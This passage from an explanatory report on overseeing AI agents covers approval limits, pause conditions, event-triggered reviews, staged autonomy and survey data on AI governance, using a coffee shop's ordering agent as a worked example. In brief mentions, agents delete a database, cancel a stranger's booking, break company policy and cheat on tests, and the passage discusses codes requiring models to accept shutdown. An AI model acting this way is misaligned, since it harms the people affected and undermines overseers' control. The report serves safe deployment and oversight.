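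No reviewer can step in within nine seconds. IMDA therefore prefers software-enforced limits over instructions that an agent may ignore. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. A token that worked only in the test environment would probably have saved the database.

However, nobody can list every harmful action in advance. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes an AI personal assistant that had to move its user up the waiting list for a gym class and cancelled somebody else's booking. CSIRO proposes combining AI supervisors, software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps, so that no single safeguard has to be perfect. The proposal has no results so far. It is appealing partly because some bad steps, such as cancelling a stranger's booking, are easier to recognise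 than to foresee. Other mistakes are hard to recognise even afterwards, such as a wrong order for 60 packs of coffee, which looks the same as a correct one.

Limits can also go out of date. Suppose the shop's owner allows only one coffee order in transit at a time, which is enough while delivery takes three days. If delivery slows to ten days, the right ordering rule has two orders in transit for four days out of every six. Under the old limit, the best the agent can do is order 60 packs as soon as the last 60 arrive. The shop then sells 60 packs every ten days and makes $22.20 a day instead of $36.

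The owner could put an expiry date on every limit and permission. Tencent does something similar with CodeBuddy, its programming agent. According to IMDA, when a user gives the agent permission to edit files, it lasts for one session, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved that type of command.

Stopping an agent can also cause problems. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This is sensible for deleting data, but refusing an ordering agent's purchases would mean no coffee arrives. A written pause condition should therefore also name the person who takes over. That person needs practice because, as IMDA warns, staff may forget how to do work they have handed to agents.

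### Reviews set off by events

IMDA recommends four kinds of trigger for a review:

- a technical change, such as a new model version or a modified tool
- a change in the business or its surroundings
- unusual behaviour or worse results
- a new legal requirement

Rewording a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one.

The supplier's new warehouse belongs on this list, but a trigger works only if somebody hears about the change. Suppose the clerk learns of four out of five supplier changes on the day they happen, and a monthly check finds the rest after 15 days on average. The average delay is then three days, compared with 15 for the monthly check alone. The coffee rule loses $17.50 a day, so each change costs about $53 on average instead of $263.

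Documents need expiry dates for the same reason. Once a page expires, the agent must not use it until its owner confirms that it is still correct. This rule might have caught the old wiki page behind one of Amazon's incidents. But owners could start to confirm pages without checking them, as people do with other approval prompts. Skipping the check is harder if the owner has to enter the current delivery time instead of ticking a box.

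### Widening autonomy in stages

In October 2025, GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, first gave two programming agents to its own developers only. IMDA reports that the developers couldn't connect the agents to outside tools or use them on critical systems while GovTech built central logging and a safer way to connect approved tools. GovTech is now extending the agents to other agencies and plans to include contractors later.

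Dayos, which sells business automation software, sets the level of autonomy by type of task. It scored its internal IT requests on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
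| 30% | Corrections to accounts or to links between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

The system is suited to catching failures that consist of a single bad action. It would probably put the coffee orders in the top row because each one is small and routine, but together they lost the shop half its coffee sales. The shop's audit would therefore have to cover the shelf as well as the agent's reasoning.

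A clean record at one stage is also limited evidence of how the agent will perform at the next. If an agent places 30 orders without a serious mistake, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. If all 30 orders had a three-day delivery, they don't show how the agent copes when delivery takes ten days. After a major change, the agent should therefore go back a stage until it has a record under the new conditions.

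### Changing the metric after a failure

After a failure, the shop should find out which metric looked healthy at the time, because that metric probably needs to change. The manager can then test a new metric on the days when things went wrong. Adding unfilled online orders to the stock-cost metric would not have helped, because walk-in customers who leave without coffee place no online order. The new metric would still have improved while profit fell. Daily profit passes the test because it would have dropped from $36 to $31.

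This requires a record of the failure. IMDA recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete and using what monitoring finds to improve later tests. The shop should also keep its held-out measure unchanged when it changes the metric, or it won't be able to tell whether the change helped.

### A one-page plan for the shop

| Part | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Target | Customers find what they came for, and the shop makes a profit |
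| Metric | Daily profit, with lost sales counted as a loss; the manager owns it and may change it |
| Held-out measure | The clerk notes empty shelves at noon and at closing time; the agent never sees the notes, and nobody's bonus depends on them |
| Assumptions | Each product has a delivery time and expected daily sales, with a source, a date and an owner; the clerk confirms suppliers' terms every two days, and any figure expires after a week without confirmation |
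| Limits | The ordering software rejects coffee orders above 120 packs; new suppliers, contracts and goods the shop can't return need the manager's approval; every limit expires after three months |
| Pause | The agent stops if the cumulative sum of unfilled orders passes 9 or if a figure it needs has expired; the clerk then orders by hand |
| Reviews after events | A late delivery or a new supplier, product, shop rule or model version leads to a review the same day |
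| Reviews by the calendar | Each week, the manager reads ten random orders and compares profit with the clerk's notes; every three months, the owner asks whether the metric still fits the target |
| Stages | The agent proposes orders for a month, then orders drinks alone, then everything the shop regularly sells; a serious failure or a new model moves it back a stage |
| After a failure | Within a week, the manager records which figure looked healthy and tests any new metric on the days of the failure |

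If somebody made stock cost the metric again, the clerk's notes would show the problem on the first busy day. If the supplier moved, the clerk would find out from a driver or at the next check, a day later on average. The plan would still miss customers who have given up on the shop, because they never see the empty shelf.

### What companies say they do

Three in four businesses had an AI failure in the past year, according to an October 2026 study by BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats this figure and adds that 38% have an AI governance programme. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that 47% have a formal process for managing AI incidents. That figure needs care because a July paper by BSI (2026) gives 47% for a different measure, the use of formal AI governance processes.

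A year earlier, only 29% had a process for managing AI incidents and 24% had a governance programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. The figures come from the research behind BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), which polled more than 850 business leaders. These routines seem to be spreading, although the two studies may have asked different people different questions. BSI sells audits and certification, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

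Many companies don't change their AI governance after an incident. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) found that 80% of executives had seen an AI incident reach the board or top management within a year. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40% of those executives, or about a third of everyone surveyed, said their organisation had changed its AI governance in response. Some incidents need only a technical repair, so leaving governance unchanged isn't necessarily negligent. The survey counts malfunctioning agents, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches together, so it can't show how many incidents involved a bad metric or an outdated plan.

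Companies may also be better at monitoring AI systems than at stopping them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports an EY survey in which 81% claimed to monitor continuously whether their AI systems follow their principles. But TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could* reports research by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, in which 59% of respondents in UK businesses didn't know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a crisis. Only 21% were confident they could do it within 30 minutes. The surveys asked different people, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between what executives believe and what their staff know.

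Surveys by software vendors deserve particular caution. Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned a poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Of those in the UK, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected customers or the business, compared with 31% worldwide. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of a particular governance problem in Britain. If the sample was split evenly across countries, about 86 of the officers were British and the margin of error is around 11 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But British companies might have stricter policies or notice more violations, in which case the higher number would be a good sign.

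### What codes and laws ask for

Singapore's IMDA wrote its framework specifically for agents, but it is guidance rather than law. The first version dates from January 2026 and the update from 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework's triggers for review make it quite useful against outdated plans.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main duties on oversight cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. People must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems. A company that uses one must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk. The provider must keep collecting performance data after the sale. The Act defines AI systems as having varying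 levels of autonomy, so these duties apply to an agent that screens job applicants, though not to one that orders coffee, which is not a high-risk use.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check the current timetable before planning around either date.

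In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance asking banks to test models before use, compare their estimates with what happened, and review each model at least once a year. It was written for models that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would suit the shop's agent, but a yearly review would be far too infrequent if suppliers' terms change every ten days. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers AI more broadly and is voluntary.

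Developers also write rules for their own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a 37-page draft code in September 2026 and wants to use it in developing models from 2027. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model that reliably did this would be far less likely to cheat on a test or delete a database, but it might still let the coffee shelf run empty by placing small orders, because no rule forbids them.

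Microsoft's draft code of conduct covers only its in-house models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The company is still asking for comments and hasn't yet trained any model on the code.

### Does review reduce failures?

The available evidence shows that companies have review routines, but it doesn't show that the routines work. Neither the surveys above nor IMDA's case studies compare failures in the same companies before and after they introduced a routine, and none of the surveys assigned routines at random. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences but doesn't report how many mistakes its audits found.

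Some surveys link oversight to better results. In the EY survey, UK companies with an AI oversight committee reported 35% more revenue growth and 40% more cost savings. A company that is growing quickly can more easily afford a committee, so the growth may have come first.

Springer Professional summarises a study in which the few companies with the most advanced practices reported 39% lower costs per AI incident. Better detection could produce this reduction without preventing any incidents. If a company with ten known incidents costing $100,000 each improves its monitoring and finds ten more costing $10,000 each, its average cost per incident falls by 45%, to $55,000. The number of recorded incidents is no better a measure, because good monitoring increases it.

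A company with many shops could run a fairer test. Suppose twenty shops use the same ordering agent, and head office randomly picks ten to confirm suppliers' terms every two days while the others do it weekly. In the earlier calculation, these schedules cost $20 and about $31 a day, including the losses they fail to prevent. If the daily cost varies between shops with a standard deviation of $10, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about $4.50, so an $11 difference would probably be detectable. Staged rollouts would make such trials fairly easy, because some shops have to wait for the new system anyway.

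A single shop can at least test its reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, because a low rate may mean they approve everything. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals are bad. A clerk who rejects 2% of orders may be catching every bad order if 2% are bad, or only a tenth of them if 20% are bad. If the manager plants 20 wrong orders and the clerk stops 18, the clerk is paying attention, at least to mistakes like those. Some of the planted orders should rely on an old delivery time, and the ordering software must keep all planted orders from reaching the supplier.

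### What review costs

Companies in the Springer Professional summary spend an average of 25% of their AI budgets on using AI responsibly, and the most advanced spend 21%. The most advanced companies could still spend more money on it if their AI budgets are large enough.

The savings from autonomy are uncertain too. EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* covers a study by HFS Research and the cloud company Rackspace, in which 58% cited productivity gains but only 33% said their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case. In the IBM survey, 56% said they would carry on within set risk limits when governance falls behind, and 33% said they would wait.

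For the shop, suppose ordering by hand takes two hours a day at $20 an hour, so the agent saves $40 a day before the cost of review and errors. Confirming suppliers' terms every two days costs $10 a day, and outdated plans still cause another $10 a day in losses. Reading orders for half an hour each week adds $1.40 a day, which leaves a saving of $18.60. This slightly understates the saving, because staff who order by hand also have to keep up with suppliers' terms.

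If the manager also approves all 60 orders a day, at a minute each, that costs another $20 a day and the agent no longer saves anything. Approving only the largest tenth costs $2 a day, but the coffee order probably isn't among them, so the shop would still depend on the clerk to notice the new delivery time.
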